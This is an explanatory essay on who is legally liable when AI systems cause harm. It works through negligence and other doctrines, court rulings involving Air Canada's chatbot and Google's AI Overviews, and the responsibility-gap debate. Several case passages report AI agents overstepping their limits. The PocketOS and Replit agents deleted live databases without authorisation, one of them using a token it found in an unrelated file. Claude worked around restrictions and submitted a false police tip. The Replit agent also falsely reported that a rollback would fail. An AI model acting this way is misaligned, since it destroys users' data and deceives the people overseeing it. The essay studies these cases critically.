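# Blaming the AI for harm, and who should be liable by default

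## Who can be held liable when an AI system does harm

Liability law determines who, if anyone, must compensate a person injured by an AI system. Nearly all of the law that applies is older than AI, and few cases about AI have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly reason from general rules about accidents, employees and defective goods. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by a group of English barristers, applied such rules at length to harm that nobody set out to cause. The taskforce is an industry-led body that gives opinions on how English law applies to new technology. An American counterpart, the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is still in draft, and neither text binds a court. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, the lead drafter of the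 *Principles*, described their aim in Ballard Spahr's podcast interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require".

Liability for harm done by AI is a harder subject than ordinary accident law because any company whose AI system has done damage can reply that the system acted on its own. A specific case makes it easier to judge whether that reply should help the company.

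### An agent deletes the wrong records

Suppose a bookkeeping firm keeps a restaurant's accounts. The firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, including opening files and running programs. The agent runs on a language model that another company trained. An employee of the firm tells the agent to free up storage by removing duplicate files. The agent removes the duplicates, then deletes six years of the restaurant's invoices and payroll records along with the only backup. The restaurant has to pay an accountant to reconstruct what she can, and it misses a tax deadline.

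The developer is the company that trained the model. It chose the training data, the tests and the built-in safeguards, and did not know about the restaurant. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to work on its own behalf, in this case the bookkeeping firm. It picked this model over others and gave the agent permission to delete files. It could have required a person to approve each deletion, or kept a backup where the agent could not reach it. The user is the employee, who worded the instruction and perhaps controlled whether anyone watched the agent carry it out. The victim is the restaurant, which controlled almost nothing except whether to keep its own copies. The agent itself selected the files, but it could reach them only because the firm had connected it to them.

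Real cases usually involve more companies than this. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reform in England and Wales, describes supply chains in which different firms gather the data, train the model, adapt it to a particular job, build software around it and sell the result. One company may also do several of these jobs. The developer of the bookkeeping agent would also be a deployer if it sold the agent as its own service and ran it for customers. A company's closeness to the victim doesn't determine how much control it has over the system. In the commission's medical example, the hospital can stop using a diagnostic tool at once but may have had little say in its design, while a data company that never meets a patient may have had a large influence on the tool.

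### Four questions inside "who is to blame?"

"Who is to blame for the lost invoices?" could mean who caused the loss, who was morally at fault, who must explain it, or who must pay for it. These may be different parties.

Cause is a matter of fact, and here the harm had several causes. The agent's command erased the files, the employee's instruction started the agent, the firm's permissions let the command take effect, and something in the model's training presumably made it prone to go too far. But something can cause harm without being at fault, as when lightning burns down a barn.

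Moral blame also requires someone who knew better, or should have, and could have done otherwise. That might be a manager who switched off the approval step because it slowed everyone down, but there may be no such person.

Accountability is the duty to explain. The firm holds the agent's logs and the developer holds its test results, and the restaurant can reasonably want to see both even before anyone has shown that either company did wrong. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. A company that receives such a request doesn't have to pay damages because of it and hasn't been found at fault.

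Liability is the duty to pay, and it can fall on a party that deserves no blame. An employer that hired and supervised a clerk with perfect care still pays for the clerk's carelessness at work. Someone who behaved badly can also escape liability if the bad behaviour made no difference to the outcome. So "the agent caused it" may correctly identify the cause of the harm without settling who must pay. Much of the appeal of the excuse that the machine acted alone comes from confusing these two questions.

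### Negligence

The restaurant would probably start with its contract with the firm. If the firm promised to keep the records safe, it may have broken that promise whether a person or an AI deleted them. But the restaurant has no contract with the developer. The firm and the developer may have agreed which of them bears such losses. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that these agreements do not bind consumers or regulators. They would not bind the restaurant either.

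Where there is no contract, the main route to liability is negligence, which makes people liable for foreseeable harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which a person can sue without relying on a contract. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States at present. The English taskforce, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), saw "no conceptual reason why the law of negligence cannot be applied" to failures of AI. A claimant has to establish five things.

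The defendant must first have owed the victim a duty of care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that everyone in American law owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and that this duty extends to anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk. A duty is easy to establish for the bookkeeping firm but harder for the developer, at least in England. Tom Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises the taskforce's view that the maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others failed to test properly. Distance from the victim does not by itself rule out a duty. The modern English law of negligence grew out of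 a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the producer, not the shop, had to answer the claim.

Breach comes next, meaning that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026), draws on the taskforce's statement to list what a court would consider for AI: what was deployed, how well it had been tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps in selecting a model, and whether using AI for the job was reasonable at all. The restaurant's case against the firm looks strong on this point. An expert witness could criticise giving an agent the power to delete both the originals and the only backup without human approval, even without knowing anything about how language models work. The employee may have done nothing wrong, since "Remove the duplicates" is an ordinary instruction.

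The breach must also have caused the loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened without it. This is easy to show for the firm, since a separate backup would have saved the records. It may be very hard to show for the developer, because if nobody can work out why the model went on deleting, nobody can say with confidence whether another month of testing would have exposed the fault. English courts have some ways to deal with such gaps in the evidence. Where several parties each broke a duty and together produced a single harm, it can be enough that one of them "materially contributed to the damage", and Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule should not apply to AI. Missing logs can also count against the party that should have kept them, which bears on the burden of proof, discussed later.

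For negligence, the harm must have been a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. This element seems the hardest to prove when an AI agent acts autonomously, because the agent may do things that nobody predicted. But the Law Commission points out that the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, and that even a very small risk can qualify. It is enough if the harm was of a kind that the activity might produce. For example, it is easy to foresee that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. American lawyers differ on where foreseeability belongs in the analysis. The American Law Institute's 2010 summary of negligence law moves it from the question of duty to that of breach (Steenson, 2023).

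Damage may be the hardest element to establish in this example. Negligence law readily covers physical injury and property damage, but Ramakrishnan writes that it imposes a duty for purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If a court regarded the erased records as damaged property, the restaurant would be in the same position as any other accident victim. If the court recognized only the accountant's bill and the tax penalty as losses, the developer might have owed no duty, however careless it had been. A patient physically injured by a similar malfunction would not face this obstacle.

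The victim's own conduct also matters. If the firm had warned the restaurant to keep copies and the restaurant had ignored the warning, an English court could reduce the restaurant's damages for contributory negligence.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have traditionally reserved it for activities such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals, and van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are generally quite hesitant to extend it to others. It is unlikely to apply to the bookkeeping firm under present law. If it did, the restaurant would have to prove only that the agent destroyed its records, and would not need the evidence about permissions and backups. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts regard AI as socially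 useful, they will probably not impose strict liability on its makers.

Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. If the employee had told the agent to wipe a whole folder without looking inside, the firm would pay for the employee's negligence. If the employee did nothing wrong and only the agent erred, the rule does not apply, because it requires a wrong by somebody capable of committing one. The English taskforce takes this view, and the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, describes the American rule in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more open to vicarious liability, suggesting that a deployer able to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has the control that the employment test requires. The deployer may well have that control, but the required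 wrong would still be missing, so the restaurant would do better to argue that the firm itself was careless.

Product liability falls on the manufacturer of a defective product, and sometimes on others in the supply chain. In the United States it combines strict rules with rules much like negligence. The restaurant would argue that a model is defective if it deletes files irreversibly without asking for confirmation. It would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In England that would probably fail, since according to Whittaker the relevant statute covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots. *AI Product Liability* (K&L Gates, 2026) explains that a new European Union directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, does treat software as a product. American law is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability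 claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed on the basis that its system was a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling a "game-changer", but the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it decided only that the claims could proceed.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

The agent itself cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, meaning something that can hold its own rights and duties. A legal person need not be human. Companies can be sued because the law lets them own property, make contracts and answer claims in court. An AI system can do none of this in its own name. Even if a judge entered judgment against the agent, the restaurant could not collect from it because it has no bank account.

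A Missouri bill would put this into statute. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, an AI system could not own property, and the owner or user who directed or employed it would be responsible for harm it caused. Some scholars would instead give AI systems a form of legal personhood, but no such scheme helps the restaurant today. For now, most writers look for a human or a company behind the system. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) treat AI systems as agents without personhood whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable human principals.

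An AI system can cause harm without anyone being liable for it. If the firm and the developer both took all reasonable care, and no stricter rule applied, the restaurant could have to bear its own loss. The Law Commission observes that this already happens with harms that don't involve AI, and that the question is whether a particular gap in liability is acceptable given what liability is for.

### Does autonomy change what the humans owe?

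Of the five parties involved in the deletion of the records, only the humans and their companies can owe anything. The central question is whether calling the agent autonomous changes what any of them owe. A defendant who uses the autonomy defence argues that it does, and that they are not liable because the AI caused the harm by its own action.

Blaming the AI has some merit as a defense. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) finds that current law relies on two kinds of control: the user's control over what the system produces, and the developer's ability to foresee how people will use it and what harm may result. An agent that works unsupervised weakens both. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the bookkeeper who typed one sentence about duplicates foresaw few of them. A defendant could also argue that the agent's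 unexpected act was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the harm.

But every duty in the example concerns what people did before the agent deleted anything. They chose the model, set its permissions and decided to do without a second backup. Daria Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, warns that describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable can mislead anyone judging whether existing liability rules are adequate, since the harm reaches its victims through applications of the technology and a long chain of human conduct. Mandagere reports that the English taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts, even deliberate ones, usually do not break the chain of causation. Autonomy might even increase the firm's duties, because a tool that picks which files to delete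 needs much more supervision than one that deletes only the files a person has ticked.

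## What operators say when their AI systems do harm

Companies rarely tell a court that their AI system is to blame for the harm it did. They are more likely to mention the system in a blog post or an apology. In several well-known incidents, the blame came from a headline writer or from text the AI had generated. Of the companies discussed here, only Air Canada came close to using the autonomy defence before a tribunal, and the tribunal wrote the words that made the case famous.

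A sentence such as "the agent deleted the data" can serve several purposes. In a legal denial, a company asks a court or tribunal to rule that it owes nothing. In a public explanation, it tells customers or reporters what happened, usually to protect its reputation. A technical description explains how the failure happened, to help prevent another. A company can also admit fault while naming the model that acted. Only the legal denial is a direct attempt to escape liability, although a public explanation may prepare for one.

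### Two denials in court

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for a partial refund within a week and then spent months pursuing it.

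In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted in an email to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took a claim for $880 to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada denied liability there.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, noted that the airline did not explain why. He wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. The "separate legal entity"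 line is Rivers' summary of what the argument implied, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada. The ruling does not reproduce the airline's own text, so it does not show whether Air Canada wrote anything about the chatbot's legal status.

Taken literally, the airline's argument covered its human staff as well as its software. A company that disowns what its call-centre workers tell customers is probably claiming that only its official terms bind it. It isn't claiming that the workers are autonomous. Air Canada's other arguments fit this reading. It relied on its tariff, which sets out its contract terms, and pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. So the most famous example of the autonomy defence may have been an ordinary but badly made argument about which terms bound the company.

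The argument failed either way. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. He reasoned that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The airline never produced the tariff. It had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

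The ruling is weak evidence about how the autonomy defence would fare in a serious case. The sum was small, an employee represented the airline, and nobody developed the argument. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the software may have been following a script.

Google, which had far more at stake, made a different argument in Munich. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May and reported in the press in June, a regional court ordered Google to stop displaying false statements about two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, then answered the query with "Yes". It also described subscription traps and frequent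 changes of name, and advised readers on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

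In court, Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which automatically displays information from other people's websites. Under German law, such an intermediary has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation, and Google said the complaints had not shown one. Google also said that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. It thus placed the responsibility on the websites that supplied the material and on the readers who failed to check it, and did not argue that the AI had acted by itself.

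Google added that it had met any duty to review the text, because machine learning had since revised it. But if Google takes credit for its system's corrections, it can't easily deny responsibility for the system's errors, as it does in the rest of its case.

The court rejected the comparison with ordinary search results. The summary had its own wording and structure, and it contained claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google had influence over its algorithms. Google could have compared the summary with the sources without contacting anyone, but it had not done so even after the complaints.

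The court's last reason bears most directly on the autonomy defence. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the false statements. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious falsehood would have no adequate remedy against anyone. So the fact that no human had written the statements counted in favour of attributing them to Google.

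The fact that an algorithm produces AI overviews seems to have hurt Google a second time. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that the court denied them the free-speech protection that a person's opinions might have for this reason. By that account, the summary lacked this protection even though the court treated it as Google's own statement when deciding who had to withdraw it.

The judgment is narrower than some of the headlines about it. The publishers won an interim injunction but no damages, and the court rejected some of their requests. The German rule behind the judgment applies regardless of fault, so the court did not have to find that Google had been careless. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. Google has said it will appeal. In a statement carried by The Decoder's *Landmark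 German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), it repeated a milder version of its argument in court, describing the overviews as designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a view much closer to Google's. It reasoned that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm thinks this fits better with the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries. But the Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the court was deciding whether the summaries were Google's own commercial communication. A summary can contain a falsehood that appears in none of its sources even if it isn't Google's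 commercial communication. Until a higher court rules, companies in Germany can still make this kind of intermediary argument.

### Two "confessions" from coding agents

The incident at PocketOS in April 2026 closely resembles the bookkeeping example. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. One of its coding agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains and did not realise that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to vanish as well.

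The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer on X as a written confession. The answer listed the agent's safety rules and stated that the agent had broken all of them. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, checked nothing, and run a destructive command that nobody had asked for.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane treated this text as evidence against Cursor, whose marketing had promised guardrails against destructive actions. He argued that if the agent could list the rules and still break them, then written instructions to a model are only advice, and real limits have to be built into the systems that the agent connects to. He criticized Railway more harshly because its interface let a single command erase a live database without asking for confirmation. He called the event "a Cursor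 failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He also mentioned that he had contacted lawyers, and if his post had a legal purpose, it was to make Cursor and Railway liable.

Crane's list left out PocketOS, and a reader accused him of blaming everyone else. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes his reply: "We owned our mistake. Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He also asked whether a driver who crashes is to blame for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison is partly fair, since a carmaker can bear some liability for a missing airbag even if the driver was careless. But American Legal Blogger (2026) points to another failure at PocketOS, where nobody had configured the agent to wait for human approval before an irreversible command. The blog suggests that whoever set up Cursor may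 have relied on it too much.

PocketOS was also a deployer with its own customers. The car rental firms had people arriving to collect vehicles and no record of who they were. Crane says he spent the weekend helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, when he could have told them that they were all victims of a rogue AI.

Abdelwahab, a member of Railway's staff, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it "decided" deletion was a reasonable step. But he also describes what Railway had got wrong. Its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the older programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Narrower tokens did exist, contrary to what Crane had written, but Railway's screens did not make it obvious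 which one to choose. Railway recovered the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only looked unavailable. Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions through the interface would also be reversible for 48 hours. That Railway published its own design faults suggests it was not trying to put all the blame on the agent.

A similar confession had circulated nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, described by SFist (2025), the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked".

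According to Fortune (2025), the Replit agent told Lemkin that the rollback function would not work in this case. It did work, and he got the data back. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's account.

This is a good reason to distrust such confessions in general. When someone asks a language model why it did something, the model composes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, including its instructions and the commands it has run. The answer is not a record of the process that produced the earlier command. An investigator may still learn from it which rules the agent had in its context, and anyone with the logs can check its account of the commands. But people say "I panicked" after accidents, and a model trained on human writing would produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

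The first person singular also distorts the account of who was at fault. The PocketOS text focuses on the agent's failure to verify, ask and read the manual. It does not mention that the token was far too powerful or that Railway's interface carried out deletions immediately, though these are the faults that people could correct. An investigator who relied only on the confession would not learn why the agent was able to erase the database.

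Journalists still like to feature the confessions. PC Gamer's headline described the agent as "cheerfully" admitting what it had done, and American Legal Blogger credits Crane with *not* simply blaming the AI, despite what the headlines suggested. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quoted a "humbled" Claude agent as admitting its own carelessness. In each of these stories the AI generated the text that blamed it, but someone who reads only headlines like these could easily conclude that companies everywhere are blaming their AI systems.

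### Apologies under Grok's name

The confusion gets worse when a company and its chatbot publish from the same account. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Four days later xAI posted an apology from the Grok account. xAI traced the behaviour to an update in the code that fed material to the bot. For 16 hours, the update had left Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts. xAI said that this code was separate from the underlying language model, that the company had removed the code, and that it would publish the bot's new instructions. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

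xAI's explanation is nearly the reverse of the autonomy defence. It clears the model and blames software that xAI's own people had written and switched on. That may be commercially convenient, since the model is what xAI sells, but it is a poor way to escape liability. After an earlier episode, in May 2025, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which points at an employee and belongs with the cases of blamed humans discussed later.

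At the turn of 2026, the same account posted a different kind of apology. Grok had generated a sexualised image of two young girls at one user's request, and another user then asked it to write an apology. Grok wrote one full of regret, which several news outlets reported as though Grok or the company had apologised. When a different user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote that too. Meanwhile, xAI was answering reporters' emails with an automatic message accusing the traditional media of lying. Musk warned users that they would face the same consequences for making illegal content with Grok as for uploading it.

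The false apology benefited xAI. It committed the company to nothing, and readers who believed that someone had expressed regret had less reason to notice that the company had not.

Grok's apology doesn't count as xAI's statement, even though the chatbot's text about fares in *Moffatt* counted as Air Canada's, because the two companies offered their chatbots for different purposes. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its services, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. xAI did not offer Grok as its spokesman on questions of fault, and a user who can get Grok to apologize or refuse to apologize on request learns nothing about the company's position from either response. xAI may well be liable for the image, but whether it has admitted anything depends on what its people said.

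### Companies that report on their own AI

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly to Lemkin within days. He wrote that the company's agent had deleted data from the live database, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered a refund, SFist reported, and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and build a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes.

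In his first sentence, Masad says that the agent acted. In his second, he treats the event as something Replit should have made impossible, and the repairs all concern things Replit controlled. He accepts fault while still naming the model. He would also have struggled to blame another company. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer in this incident, so there was no supplier or customer between Replit and the victim.

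In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, while the company was testing the model or using it for its own work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

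The phrase "unintended model actions" presents the model as the actor and the harm as something Anthropic did not mean to happen. Lack of intent would help Anthropic against an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, but not much against a claim of negligence, which does not depend on intent. Anthropic's remedy also undercuts any suggestion that Claude was beyond its control, because the company had given Claude access to the internet. The Philadelphia police directed their anger at Anthropic's delay rather than at the model, calling the two months the company took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable".

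### How often do companies use the autonomy defence?

Sorting the main statements by what each speaker was trying to achieve leaves very few examples of the real thing.

| Speaker and forum | Where the statement placed the cause | Kind of statement | Attempt to escape liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, before the tribunal | A representative, "including a chatbot" | Legal denial | Yes |
| Google, in the Munich court | Other people's websites | Legal denial | Yes, without blaming the AI |
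| Crane, on X | Cursor and Railway | Public explanation | No, an attempt to hold suppliers responsible |
| Abdelwahab, on Railway's blog | The agent's choice and Railway's own design | Technical description | Not on its face |
| Masad of Replit, on X | Replit's agent | Acceptance of fault | No |
| xAI, on the Grok account in July 2025 | Its own code, outside the model | Technical description with an apology | Not on its face |
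| Anthropic, in its October 2026 report | Claude's workarounds | Technical description | Not on its face |

The entries marked "not on its face" need some caution. Companies know that lawyers will read what they publish, and a technical description can leave things out. Railway wrote a good deal in its post about how agents misjudge danger, and that emphasis is useful to the company because its customer had just mentioned lawyers. Still, a company that admits a safeguard was missing helps a claimant more than if it had said nothing.

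Cases like these can't establish how common the autonomy defence is, because press coverage is selective. Reporters are drawn to an agent that seems to confess, or to an airline that seems to claim its chatbot is a person, and newspapers don't cover a firm that quietly refunds a customer after its software makes a mistake. This makes machine-blaming look more common than it is. Some machine-blaming is also hidden, because most disputes never reach a judgment and a company's letters to customers and insurers usually stay private. A business could tell hundreds of people that it isn't responsible for what its AI did, and there would be no public record unless one of them was as persistent as Moffatt. The AI Incident Database catalogues incidents but doesn't count the legal claims that followed or the defences that companies raised.

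As far as the record shows, few defendants have openly argued in court that the AI did it, and the one that came closest lost. A well-advised company has little reason to put the argument so crudely. Its lawyers can say that it owed no duty to this victim, that the customer accepted the risk in the contract, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The foreseeability defence comes up again with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Courts have to take all three recognised defences seriously, and any of them can succeed without anyone claiming that a machine is responsible for itself. Google never told the Munich court that its AI had acted alone. But if the court had accepted Google's argument, a company in the publishers' position could have faced a false accusation that no human had written, with no one it could reliably force to take it down.

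## Whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does

A responsibility gap is a supposed situation in which a machine does harm and nobody is fairly responsible for it. If such gaps exist, the autonomy defence is sometimes true, at least as a moral claim. Philosophers have argued about these gaps since 2004, when Andreas Matthias coined the term.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A device's manual describes what it will do. A buyer who uses the device as described has control over it and is responsible for the results. If it does something outside the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible.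 A technician on Earth might be steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss.

Matthias then supposed that the rover learns. It records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and picks its own route from those records. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision rested on experience the rover gathered on Mars. The argument has four steps:

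1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee enough of it.
2. Over some acts of a learning machine, nobody has enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So for some acts of a learning machine, nobody is responsible.

Most of the paper defends the claim about lost control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix every error in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use. Matthias's example is a group of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, which has to adapt when a conference fills one floor for a week. Making mistakes is part of how it adapts. If a lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses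 an expensive meeting, the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias more or less took for granted that the lift isn't responsible.

Unlike these lifts, today's AI agents run on language models whose weights normally stay fixed while they work for a customer. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that a model often carries nothing over from one call to the next unless developers build in memory. The agent that deleted the restaurant's records probably did not learn to do so at the bookkeeping firm. This weakens Matthias's case a little, because the firm could have tested the same model it was going to use. But nobody can read a language model's weights either, and an agent keeps encountering files and instructions that no tester tried.

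### Weapons and the wish to punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow considered blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and an autonomous system can make choices they never encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but if it really picks its own targets, she would be punished for a choice she did not make. Sparrow argued that the machine could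 be punished only if it could suffer, and only if its suffering mattered enough that people would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He saw no prospect of such a machine. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for each death. An army that deployed the aircraft and then cited the gap in its own defence would be misusing an argument against deployment. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke disputes that the gap exists, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility.

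*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) is about more ordinary robots, such as self-driving cars. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more harm as they become more common, but a robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, and often none of these will be true. When a large team builds the robot, each member's share of any blame is small. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

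Danaher acknowledges that a strict believer in deserved punishment could deny there is a gap, since no guilty person is escaping. He answers that the frustrated wish to punish does damage of its own. People may lose trust in courts that convict nobody, or they may pick a scapegoat. One example of scapegoating is the moral crumple zone, in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see much of the debate as a continuation of an older one in philosophy about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

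### Four gaps and many hands

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI may put at risk.

The first is culpability, or deserving blame for a wrong. This is the gap Matthias described, and it would arise in the bookkeeping case if nobody at the firm or the developer had done anything blameworthy.

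Moral accountability is the duty to explain oneself to other people. The restaurant's owner asks why the agent chose those files, and the firm's manager doesn't know. The paper's own example is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because the system that produced it is opaque.

Public accountability is the same duty applied to officials. It is weaker when a government buys decision-making software from a private contractor, as some American states did for welfare benefits. When those systems made mistakes, some contractors could not or would not explain why.

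Active responsibility is the duty to see, before any harm occurs, that the system doesn't hurt people. Nobody carries out this duty if everyone involved believes it is somebody else's job. Engineers and managers, for example, may each think that safety is up to the other group. This could be why nobody set up a second backup in the bookkeeping case.

A gap in blame can arise without a learning machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no single person deserves the blame. Government departments and large companies had this problem long before AI. An automated car makes it worse by bringing together a driver, a carmaker, several software companies, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. After a crash, each may have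 a reasonable excuse.

If people escape blame because the work was divided among them, the system's autonomy isn't what excuses them. Whoever divided the work could have put one person in charge of deciding what the system was allowed to do.

### Must anyone foresee the exact act?

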